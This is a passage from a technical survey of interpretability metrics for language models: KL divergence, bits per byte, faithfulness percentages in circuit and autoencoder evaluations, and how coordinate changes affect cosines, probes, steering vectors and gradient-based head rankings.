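Once we fix the temperature, the set of outcomes and the direction, "X has twice the KL of Y" is meaningful and has a practical interpretation. Suppose someone sees tokens sampled from the original model on one prompt and must judge whether they came from the original or the altered version. Each sampled token i multiplies the odds in favour of the original by p_i / p′_i. On average, each token therefore raises the log odds by the KL.

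Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of evidence. The Paris patch, with a KL of 0.79, needs about 4 samples to provide this, and the component with a KL of 0.031 needs about 95. An intervention with twice the KL needs about half as many samples. The evidence also adds up over a longer text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) shows that the KL between two models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected KLs at each position, if the first model generates the preceding text.

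KL is not proportional to how much a difference in behaviour matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested whether KL could reveal how two models behave differently. The researchers looked for the positions where the models disagreed most, dividing KL by the sum of the two distributions' entropies to avoid places where both models were unsure. They mostly found low-level differences, such as the formatting of Markdown headings and LaTeX. KL measures how easy differences are to detect from samples, and these are easy to detect, but few users would care about them.

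### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

If an intervention changes the logits by d and the next token is y, the loss on that token, −ln p_y, changes by

ln E_p[exp(d)] − d_y.

This differs from the KL formula only in the second term, so KL is the average increase in loss on text written by the original model. The loss can fall on other text. The Paris patch raises the loss by 1.18 nats if the next word is "Paris", and lowers it by 1.82 if the next word is "Rome".

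Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 11 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Both numbers use the token as their unit, but tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models read a text of 1,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
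| Loss per token (nats) | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Perplexity | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| Total loss (nats) | 600 | 580 |
| Bits per byte | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but model B gives the text a higher probability. B's loss per token is higher only because its tokenizer splits the text into fewer, longer tokens. Even if both models gave the text the same probability, with a total loss of 600 nats, B's perplexity would be 20.1. Comparing perplexities across tokenizers therefore doesn't show which model predicts text better.

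Bits per byte restores a common unit by dividing the total loss by the length of the text:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token / ln 2)

*Byte Language Models* (2026) applies this correction to compare models across tokenizations on 18,523 documents. *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026) divides by characters instead, and reports perplexity only as a secondary figure that depends on the tokenizer. *zip2zip* (2025) studies a method that changes the tokenization while the model is running, and reports perplexity per byte (2 to the power of the bits per byte). On multilingual web text, the method raised perplexity per byte from 1.88 to 2.00 for a 4-billion-parameter model, or from 0.91 to 1.00 bits per byte.

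Bits per byte also depends on how the text is encoded. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that in UTF-8, the usual encoding, a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin one takes one. In UTF-16, both take two. Changing the encoding of a single text multiplies every model's score by the same factor, so the models' ranking stays the same. But switching from UTF-8 to UTF-16 halves the bits per byte of an English text and raises that of a Khmer text by half, so we can't use the measure to say which language a model predicts better.

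Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so its score depends only on the vocabulary size and the number of tokens per byte. On English web text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo explain that a tokenizer built from data turns common strings into single tokens, which makes ordinary text more probable before the model is trained.

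There is a proof that no metric can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best expected score, models that agree on the probability of every text get the same score, and all untrained models get the same score. The test for meaningfulness requires the second property for claims about predicting text, and bits per byte has it. The objection does show that bits per byte scores a model together with its tokenizer, so we can't credit a better score to the network alone.

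Lower bits per byte also does not always mean better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. For each of four benchmarks, they correlated the models' bits per byte on the benchmark's text with their scores on it. The correlations ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, where a strong negative correlation would mean that fewer bits go with better scores.

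To find out why, they split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer with the same chain rule that describes merging. The first part depends on the probability that the model gives any of the listed options, and the second on the probability that it chooses the right one among them. In 49 trained models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the first part, which has no effect on accuracy.

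## Percentages recovered in circuit and autoencoder evaluations

A logit difference of 2 or a KL divergence of 0.3 nats doesn't tell us how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for. Researchers therefore compare the circuit with two reference runs, one of the full model and one of the model with everything ablated. They then ablate everything except the circuit and calculate

recovery = (score of circuit − score of ablated model) / (score of full model − score of ablated model).

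The percentage recovered places a circuit's score on a scale where the ablated model is 0% and the full model is 100%. If the logit difference is 0 for the ablated model, 2 for the circuit and 4 for the full model, the circuit recovers 50%. Many papers call this percentage the circuit's faithfulness.

### What the percentage survives

Replacing every score m with am + b doesn't change this percentage, because a and b cancel, as the 1.8 and the 32 did for the two rises in temperature. A percentage recovered is therefore meaningful for any score on an interval scale, which is why it seems to need no unit. If the score is a logit difference, changing the sampling temperature doesn't change the percentage either, because it divides all three scores by the same number.

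The cancellation requires the same a and b in all three runs. Raw logits don't meet this condition, because the shift can differ from run to run. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) divides the correct answer's logit by the highest logit before calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose this ratio is 1 for the full model, 0.2 for the ablated model and 8/10 for the circuit, which therefore recovers 75%. Adding 10 to every logit in the circuit's run raises its ratio to 18/20 and its recovery to 88%. Adding 1,000 instead raises the recovery above 99%. The circuit's probabilities are the same in all three cases, and the correct answer is still 2 nats behind the top token.

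### Changing the score changes the percentage

Switching from one shift-invariant score to another is usually not a linear change. If only two tokens have any noticeable probability, we can calculate the other scores from the logit differences of 0, 2 and 4:

| Score | Ablated model | Circuit | Full model | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Probability of the answer | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 79% |
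| Log probability of the answer | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.018 | 84% |
| KL from the full model | 0.603 | 0.073 | 0 | 88% |

All four rows describe the same three runs. The last three percentages are higher because probability, log probability and KL change less as the logit difference rises, so the first 2 nats change them more than the last 2. Lowering the temperature from T = 2 to T = 0.5 also raises the percentage for probability from 61% to 96%, while the percentage for the logit difference stays at 50%.

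*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) follows earlier work in calling a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85%. With the ablated and full models above, a circuit that recovers 85% by probability recovers only 58% by logit difference, so whether it counts as faithful depends on which score is used.

The cut-off can also affect comparisons between models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on the IOI task, by the number of connections a circuit needs to reach a given percentage. The two models tied at 85%, but the adversarially trained one needed substantially fewer connections at 90% and 95%.

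### Where to put 0%

The percentage also depends on the ablated model. Subtracting the recovery from 1 gives the circuit's shortfall:

1 − recovery = (score of full model − score of circuit) / (score of full model − score of ablated model)

Changing only the ablated model's score multiplies every circuit's shortfall from 100% by the same factor. Suppose the score is the log-probability of Paris minus that of Rome, and it is 4 nats for the full model and 2 and 3 nats for two circuits. If the ablated model scores 0, the circuits recover 50% and 75%. If it scores −4, they recover 75% and 87.5%. The first circuit's shortfall is twice the second's in both cases, so we can compare shortfalls without specifying the ablated model's score. We do need to specify it to compare the percentages recovered, because their ratio changes from 1.5 to about 1.17.

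Changing the ablation method usually changes the circuit's own score too, because researchers use the same method to ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how much this matters for the IOI circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's average logit difference, where 0% means that the two names have equal logits on average.

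That study had replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with their averages over prompts containing three different names. Miller and colleagues varied three choices: whether to ablate whole components or single connections, whether to substitute averages or activations from one other prompt (resample ablation), and whether to treat the circuit as specific to certain token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections at specific positions, which matches the original hypothesis best, gave a median score well above 100%. Averaging over more prompts also gave a higher score.

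They also tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports a player is known for. When they replaced all activations with averages, the model's accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those activations favoured a wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero removes everything they carry, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with their average over similar prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. A claim such as "the circuit recovers 87%" is therefore meaningful only once we name the ablation and the score.

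In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored four IOI circuits under three ablation methods, using a separate 0% anchor for each. One was the manual circuit, and the others came from the search algorithms ACDC, EAP-IG (which estimates the importance of connections from gradients) and Edge Pruning (which learns which connections to keep).

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
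|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 95.6% | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| ACDC | 116.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| EAP-IG | 98.7% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Edge Pruning | 148.6% | 100.2% | 97.1% |

The Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from 100% under mean ablation and the closest under resample ablation. The circuit that best matches the model therefore depends on the ablation, even though the score is always a logit difference.

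### Optimal ablation

The last column uses a method that Li and Janson proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* to make the choice of ablation less arbitrary. They replace a component's output with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the full model's, and they find this constant by gradient descent.

Li and Janson argue that ablating a component can do damage in two ways. It deletes the component's information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, for example by making the model treat the prompt as a different one. They call this second effect spoofing, and their method aims to minimise it.

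They prove that no other ablation that ignores the input can give a lower expected loss. Such a method draws its replacement value from a distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements. The best constant can't do worse than this average. The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation, as long as resampling picks the other prompt independently. It doesn't cover methods that use a matched prompt with only the names changed, because the replacement still depends on the input.

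On the IOI task, Li and Janson used KL divergence to measure the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Optimal ablation gives the model no more information about the prompt than the older methods do, so most of the damage from those methods was avoidable.

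This is a good reason to prefer optimal ablation when the question is how much the model relies on a component's information about the input. But the best constant depends on the set of prompts and the measure of damage, so a researcher has to state both. The constant can also supply whatever effect is common to all the prompts, such as making names more likely, so the method doesn't show how the model comes to predict a name rather than another kind of word.

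The right anchor may also be a control experiment. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether models' explanations of their answers draw on their internal record of a cue. The models were given multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and were then asked to explain their answers. In one model, intervening on a direction that predicted the cue had a large effect, but a direction from the same procedure with scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. If the scrambled direction is taken as 0%, only 24% to 39% of the effect remains as evidence about the cue.

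### Scores above 100%

A circuit scores above 100% if it does the task better than the full model. Conmy and colleagues found some IOI circuits that do. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports such values as overshoot instead of cutting them off at 100%. Reporting overshoot is helpful, but a rule that accepts every circuit above 85% would still accept one at 300%. If the aim is to match the model, the distance from 100% is a better measure.

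An average of 100% can also hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score varied between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers arise when the full model's score is close to the anchor, which makes the formula's denominator almost zero.

There are two ways to average over prompts. We can calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages (a mean of ratios), or average the scores first and then calculate one percentage (a ratio of means). Suppose the ablated model's logit difference is 0 on both of two prompts:

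| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |
| Ratio of means | 2.05 | 1.8 | 88% |
| Mean of ratios | | | 338% |

The circuit differs from the full model by 1 nat on prompt 1 and only 0.5 nats on prompt 2, but prompt 2 dominates the mean of ratios. If the full model's logit difference on prompt 2 were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the mean of ratios would be −263% and the ratio of means would be 92%.

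The ratio of means is a weighted average of the percentages for each prompt, where the weight is the gap between the full and ablated models, so prompts on which the model shows little of the behaviour count for little. The mean of ratios is less stable, but it does better on the test for meaningfulness because it does not change when the scores on each prompt are rescaled by a different factor, while the ratio of means allows only a common factor. This extra invariance is of little use here, because a change of temperature rescales all prompts equally.

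*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) used a mean of ratios to study garden-path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong structure. For example, "The guitarist knew the song" could be a complete sentence, or it could continue with "was too long". The score was the logit difference between two tokens, one fitting each reading. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, a circuit of 155 features for sentences of this kind had a faithfulness of 0.20. A circuit of 65 features for another kind, such as "After the politician signed the bill", had a faithfulness of 3.48.

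Hanna and Mueller think the second circuit probably lacks many of the features that favour the garden-path reading. In support, they found that faithfulness approached 1, though not steadily, as they added features. Missing features would produce a high score under either way of averaging. But a few sentences with small denominators could also raise a mean of ratios to 3.48, so we can't conclude from the score that the circuit's average logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's.

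*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a ratio of means. Both papers cite the same 2024 work by Samuel Marks and colleagues for their method, so readers comparing two faithfulness scores should check the formulas.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied the problem of small denominators in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They measured unfaithfulness, which is how far the recovery is from 1, on single sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. For one sentence in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but larger circuits reached about 80. The worst scores usually came from sentences where the full model's behaviour, the denominator, was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these sentences. Wu and colleagues conclude that extreme scores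 usually come from the normalisation rather than a bad circuit, and that averages should be more lenient towards sentences with weak behaviour. A ratio of means is automatically more lenient towards these sentences.

### Loss recovered by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activation as a combination of a few active features, chosen from a list of many thousands. The rewriting is not exact. To measure how much it loses, researchers replace the activation with the autoencoder's version, let the rest of the model run, and record the loss on the next token. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, defines the loss recovered as

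(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H* is the loss with the autoencoder's version, H_orig is the original loss, and H₀ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros therefore scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains.

Zero is a very weak baseline. If the autoencoder works on the residual stream, setting the stream to zero erases everything the model has computed up to that layer and gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. The loss can become so large that even a poor reconstruction seems close to perfect by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 3 nats per token and the loss after zeroing is 12. The table compares the anchor of 12 with a stricter one of 6, which might come from a well-chosen constant activation.

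| | Loss | Recovered, anchor 12 | Recovered, anchor 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder A | 3.45 | 95% | 85% |
| Autoencoder B | 3.90 | 90% | 70% |

Autoencoder A scores 95%, yet it raises the model's perplexity from 20 to 32. Unlike in circuit evaluations, changing the anchor here doesn't affect the autoencoders' own losses, so B's shortfall is twice A's under both anchors and the ranking stays the same. The increase in loss, 0.45 nats per token for A and 0.90 for B, doesn't depend on the anchor, so it is worth reporting next to the percentage.

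Zeroing is still common. For example, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to evaluate autoencoders on 1,000 text sequences. Recent scores tend to be high and close together. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered for Qwen3-8B autoencoders trained on different amounts of data. In two series with randomly selected data, a hundredfold increase in data raised the score from 0.948 to 0.958 and from 0.953 to 0.966. These gains of 0.010 and 0.013 reduced the shortfall from 1 by 19% and 28%, percentages that would be the same with any other anchor.

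A high score also doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one half of the network keeps its random starting values. These versions did only modestly worse on the loss and KL tests from *SAEBench*. A version whose features could move only slightly from their random starting directions did about as well as the fully trained ones, and sometimes better. *SAEBench* treats a good trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features as necessary but not sufficient.

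### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Converting scores to percentages doesn't change the order of circuits for the same task in the same model with the same anchors, so normalisation can't correct a score that ranks circuits wrongly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often faithfulness scores do this by checking, for pairs of circuits of equal size, whether the one with the better score also reproduced the model's answers better.

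Their main faithfulness score was the negative KL divergence from the full model, averaged over 100 prompts. They measured behaviour by the share of another 100 prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. For the Greater-Than task, they instead counted how often the circuit completed the year correctly. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the behavioural measure.

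They first swapped components in and out of known circuits, without using a search algorithm. On four tasks in pretrained language models, KL under resample ablation misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when they set the activations outside the circuit to zero instead of resampling them, and the higher-ranked circuit in a misranked pair was on average 26 percentage points worse.

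They then ran four search algorithms 30 times per task and compared the circuits each one found. The table shows the results for the same four tasks, again using KL and resample ablation.

| Search algorithm | Pairs misranked | Average loss in behaviour when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

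Other scores had the same problem. Over all four algorithms, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and a difference in probabilities 17.6%. A score can therefore be unaffected by adding the same constant to every logit and still rank the worse circuit higher.

However, the average losses are small. Each circuit answered 100 prompts with three different sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1 point is three answers out of 300. Some of these misrankings may be due to chance. KL and agreement can also legitimately differ, because a tiny change can flip an answer when two tokens are nearly tied.

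Geng and colleagues suggest that many misrankings occur because ablation changes the inputs to components inside the circuit. A circuit can then score well because it works with the replaced activations rather than because it does what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points, in which KL ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the original activations outside the circuits and checked whether KL then ranked the better circuit higher.

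This reversed the wrong preference in 96 of the 100 pairs, both on the prompts used to find the restoration and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which made success more likely. The restored activations may also have supplied information that the circuit could not compute itself. The result shows that the replaced activations contributed to these wrong choices, but it doesn't provide a better score.

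Geng and colleagues also measured the behavioural standard under resample ablation. If replaced activations can distort the KL score, they can also distort the answers used to judge that score. The experiment therefore shows that two measures of an ablated circuit often disagree, but it does not show which circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

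A circuit can also agree with the model on most prompts without reproducing its errors. In the IOI experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time. They therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got wrong. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit recovered 95.6% of the logit difference but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. In another test, on new prompts, adding 63 attention heads at particular token positions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the prompts the model got right fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

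## Cosines, probe directions and steering strengths inside the model

Logit differences, KL divergences and percentages recovered describe a model's output. Researchers also report numbers about the vectors inside a model, such as the cosine between two directions. These numbers depend on another convention, the choice of coordinates for those vectors.

A token's logit is u · h, where h is the final hidden vector and u is the token's unembedding vector. For any invertible matrix A, with A⁻ᵀ as its inverse transpose,

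(A⁻ᵀu) · (Ah) = u · h.

Replacing every hidden vector h by Ah and every unembedding vector u by A⁻ᵀu leaves every logit the same. Take A = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first entry of every hidden vector by 10 and divides the first entry of every unembedding vector by 10. The hidden vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine rises from 0 to 99/101, or about 0.98, while the model's output stays the same.

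Most transformers allow this edit. Their last normalisation step ends by multiplying each entry by a learned factor, so we can multiply the first factor by 10 and divide the first column of the unembedding matrix by 10. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that the training objective has the same value for both versions, because it depends on these vectors only through the probabilities. They see no obvious reason to expect ordinary cosines to reflect meaning.

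### Which changes a transformer permits

In the rest of the network, normalisation steps and nonlinearities rule out many changes of coordinates. RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides the residual stream by the root mean square of its entries. Multiplying one entry by 10 changes this divisor, so it usually changes the output. Rotating the whole stream leaves the output unchanged if we adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it. Tripling everything that the embedding and the components write to the stream also leaves the output unchanged, because RMSNorm then divides by three times as much. Rotation and tripling both preserve cosines in the residual stream, but tripling changes lengths.

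LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average entry of the residual vector from each entry. A component can therefore add the same number to every entry without affecting anything the model does, and this number can vary with the input, like the constant we can add to all logits. Adding it can change cosines between raw residual vectors, but not cosines computed after subtracting each vector's average entry. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, also caution that LayerNorm, biases and nonlinearities reduce the freedom an idealised transformer would have.

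Attention heads allow more changes to the weights that preserve the output. A head uses matrices to compute a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at each position it can attend to. The dot products of the query with the keys determine how much weight each value gets, and an output matrix writes the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves which changes to these matrices preserve the output, assuming that the matrices have full rank and that inputs can vary each head's attention sufficiently.

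| Part of the attention layer | Permitted change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | multiply queries by any invertible matrix and keys by its inverse transpose | every query–key dot product |
| Queries and keys with rotary embeddings | rotate each pair of entries equally in both, and scale it by s in queries and 1/s in keys | the dot product at every distance |
| Values and output matrix | multiply values by any invertible matrix and undo this in the output matrix | what the head writes to the stream |
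| Order of the heads | any reordering | the sum of their outputs |

Rotary embeddings, which many recent models use, encode a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in its query and key. For vectors of 64 entries, they cut the freedom in the queries and keys from 4,096 (64²) adjustable numbers per head to 64. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) adds that heads that share the same keys also share this freedom. Rotary embeddings don't affect the freedom in the values.

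Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. In GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the permitted changes preserved the output to machine precision, while other changes caused large errors.

*GaugeQuant* (2026) finds that an MLP's weights can't fully absorb a rotation of its neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The weights can still absorb a reordering of the neurons.

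The freedom in queries and keys affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosines with one another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that a permitted change to the keys can make KeyDiff discard different tokens. They accept that KeyDiff works but dispute that key cosines explain why. They suggest replacing the cosines with the mean squared difference between the attention scores that two keys would get from the model's actual queries. No permitted change alters this measure, because it depends only on query–key dot products.

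### What two equivalent models share

Lee and Kondor prove a converse for the final layer. Suppose two models have final hidden vectors of the same dimension d and give the same logits on every input. If the hidden vectors span all d dimensions and both unembedding matrices have rank d, then exactly one invertible matrix maps the first model's hidden vectors to the second's. If each token also has a learned bias, the map can include a fixed shift, making it affine. If the models agree only on probabilities, their unembedding vectors can also differ by a vector that is the same for every token. If the outputs agree only approximately, the map matches the hidden vectors approximately, with an error that depends on the unembedding matrix.

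Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as the language of a text. A linear probe computes w · h + b. If the second model's hidden vectors are Ah, the probe with weights A⁻ᵀw and the same b gives the same score on every input. By the theorem, then, a linear probe can detect French in the final layer of both models or of neither. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a similar "all-or-none" theorem. These results don't cover earlier layers, where two models with the same output may compute quite differently.

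Lee and Kondor also find that, among families of probes that can be freely added and rescaled and have a limited number of adjustable coefficients, only polynomials up to a fixed degree have this stability. Probes restricted to a few products of entries lack it, because a change of coordinates spreads these products over many others. A claim such as "the information is in entries 7 and 12" is therefore not meaningful for the final layer if every invertible change of coordinates is allowed.

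### How fitting a probe brings the coordinates back

The linear probe that a researcher finds may depend on the coordinates, even though the existence of a good one doesn't. Researchers often add an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Yao and colleagues note that with this penalty, only rotations, reflections and shifts leave the result unchanged.

Suppose we fit a probe without a bias to one example, h = (1, 1) with target 1, by minimising (1 − w · h)² + |w|². The solution is w = (1/3, 1/3), which gives a new vector (1, −1) a score of 0. If we multiply the first entry of each vector by 10 and refit, the solution becomes (10/102, 1/102), and the new vector, now (10, −1), gets a score of 0.97. The refitted probe relies more on the first entry because a weight one tenth as large now has the same effect and adds less to the penalty.

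Without the penalty, both fits would give the same predictions if the examples determined the weights. But when activation vectors have thousands of entries and the researcher has only a few hundred examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the set gradient descent finds again depends on the coordinates. Whitening the activations first, so that all directions have equal variance, removes this dependence if the data vary in every direction, but it can also amplify directions that contain only noise.

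### Steering vectors and probe directions

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. It is often the average activation on prompts that show the behaviour minus the average on prompts that don't. If each activation h becomes Ah, this difference v becomes Av, so adding 2v in the original model has the same effect as adding 2Av in the transformed one. A steering strength reported as a multiple of v therefore keeps its meaning under any invertible A, but one reported as a vector length does so only if A is a rotation.

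Yao and colleagues found that common steering methods scale their vectors differently. Contrastive Activation Addition equalises vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers, although the residual stream's norm grows from layer to layer. Activation Addition uses the difference between activations without normalising it, so a coefficient of 5 describes different interventions in the two methods. Inference-Time Intervention scales a unit-length direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so the coefficient keeps its meaning when all activations are rescaled by the same factor.

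Removing a direction from an activation also depends on the coordinates, because they determine which vectors are perpendicular. Removing (1, 1) from the perpendicular vector (1, −1) changes nothing. After the stretch by 10, the same operation removes (10, 1) from (10, −1) and leaves about (0.20, −1.98). Yao and colleagues point out that Arditi and colleagues, in a well-known study of refusal, added a difference in means in one experiment and projected the same vector out in another. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims.

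Comparing a probe with a steering vector is riskier, because the two change differently. Suppose both are (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. After the stretch, the steering vector is (10, 1) and the probe is (0.1, 1), so their cosine falls to 0.20. Their dot product stays 2. It is the better number to report, because it also measures how much adding the steering vector raises the probe's score. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that detects it, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1.

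Adding a probe's weights directly to the activations has the same problem. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this a type mismatch and propose "dual steering". They compute the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's probabilities, and move h until this average has changed by a multiple of the probe's weights. A change of coordinates multiplies both the average and the probe's weights by A⁻ᵀ, so the result doesn't depend on the coordinates. They prove that when a solution exists, its output distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original among those of all hidden vectors with the same probe score.

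In a test that steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs in a sentence, dual steering moved probability from words like "maintain" to "maintains". Adding the probe's weights also gave a lot of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way.

The table shows which metrics stay meaningful in two cases. The middle column covers a residual stream with RMSNorm, and the last column covers the final vector when we allow every change that preserves the logits.

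| Quantity | Rotation and common rescaling | Any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two activation vectors | yes | no |
| Length of a steering vector | no | no |
| Steering strength in multiples of the difference in means | yes | yes |
| Predictions of an unpenalised probe with a unique fit | yes | yes |
| Predictions of a probe with a fixed L2 penalty | no | no |
| Cosine between a probe and a steering vector | yes | no |
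| Dot product of a probe and a steering vector | yes | yes |

### Autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is the decoder bias, f_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is its decoder vector. Doubling f₁ and halving d₁ leaves the approximation unchanged. We can double f₁ by doubling the feature's encoder weights and bias, along with any activation threshold.

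Each feature's activation is therefore on a ratio scale with its own unit. We can say that a feature is twice as active on text 1 as on text 2, but not that feature A is more active than feature B. For example, a feature with an activation of 8 and a decoder vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 4, while a feature with an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of length 2 adds one of length 6. Researchers can compare features by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector, or by fixing all decoder vectors at length 1. The lengths of the added vectors still depend on the coordinates of the model's own activations.

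Yao and colleagues distinguish this freedom from a change of the model's coordinates. If we replace h with Ah and adjust the encoder and decoder to match, every feature activation stays the same. But a new autoencoder trained on Ah may find different features, because its loss is the squared length of the reconstruction error, and stretching the space changes that length.

### Gradient scores

Some researchers rank attention heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and prune the heads with the smallest gradients. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) tests whether these rankings stay the same under weight changes that preserve the model's output. Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c preserves the output, but divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. If the two gradients have lengths 3 and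 4, their combined length is 5. With c = 10, the lengths become 0.3 and 40, and the combined length is about 40. Kim proves that if every head has nonzero gradients, rescaling the heads this way can produce any ranking.

Kim rescaled heads in classifiers trained on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and checked that no prediction changed. In 66 tests on single layers, the median overlap between the three highest-ranked heads before and after rescaling was 1/3. In 14 further tests, Kim pruned the lowest-ranked 15% of heads across all layers. The largest accuracy gap was in an ELECTRA model that classified the sentiment of sentences, even though the lists of heads to prune under the original and rescaled gradients differed in only four of 22 heads. Accuracy was 50.92%, about the same as guessing, after pruning by the original gradients and 94.84% after pruning by the rescaled ones.

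Three remedies gave identical selections before and after rescaling in every test:

- Ablate each head and measure the change in the output.
- Multiply the length of each gradient by the length of the weights it belongs to, so that c cancels.
- Rescale each pair of matrices to equal lengths before computing gradients.

The second and third remedies handle rescaling but not every invertible change. For the general case, Kim derives a score from the product of the two matrices, but this score can't rank the dimensions inside that product. Kim also warns that invariance does not guarantee a useful ranking. After balancing, both versions of a model lose the same heads, but this can still harm accuracy.

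These rescalings occur in practice, since some compression tools rescale or rotate weights before pruning. Ordinary training leaves smaller imbalances. In eight public models, Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance the pairs. But even mild rescaling changed the accuracy after pruning by 17.89 percentage points in one task.

### An inner product that survives

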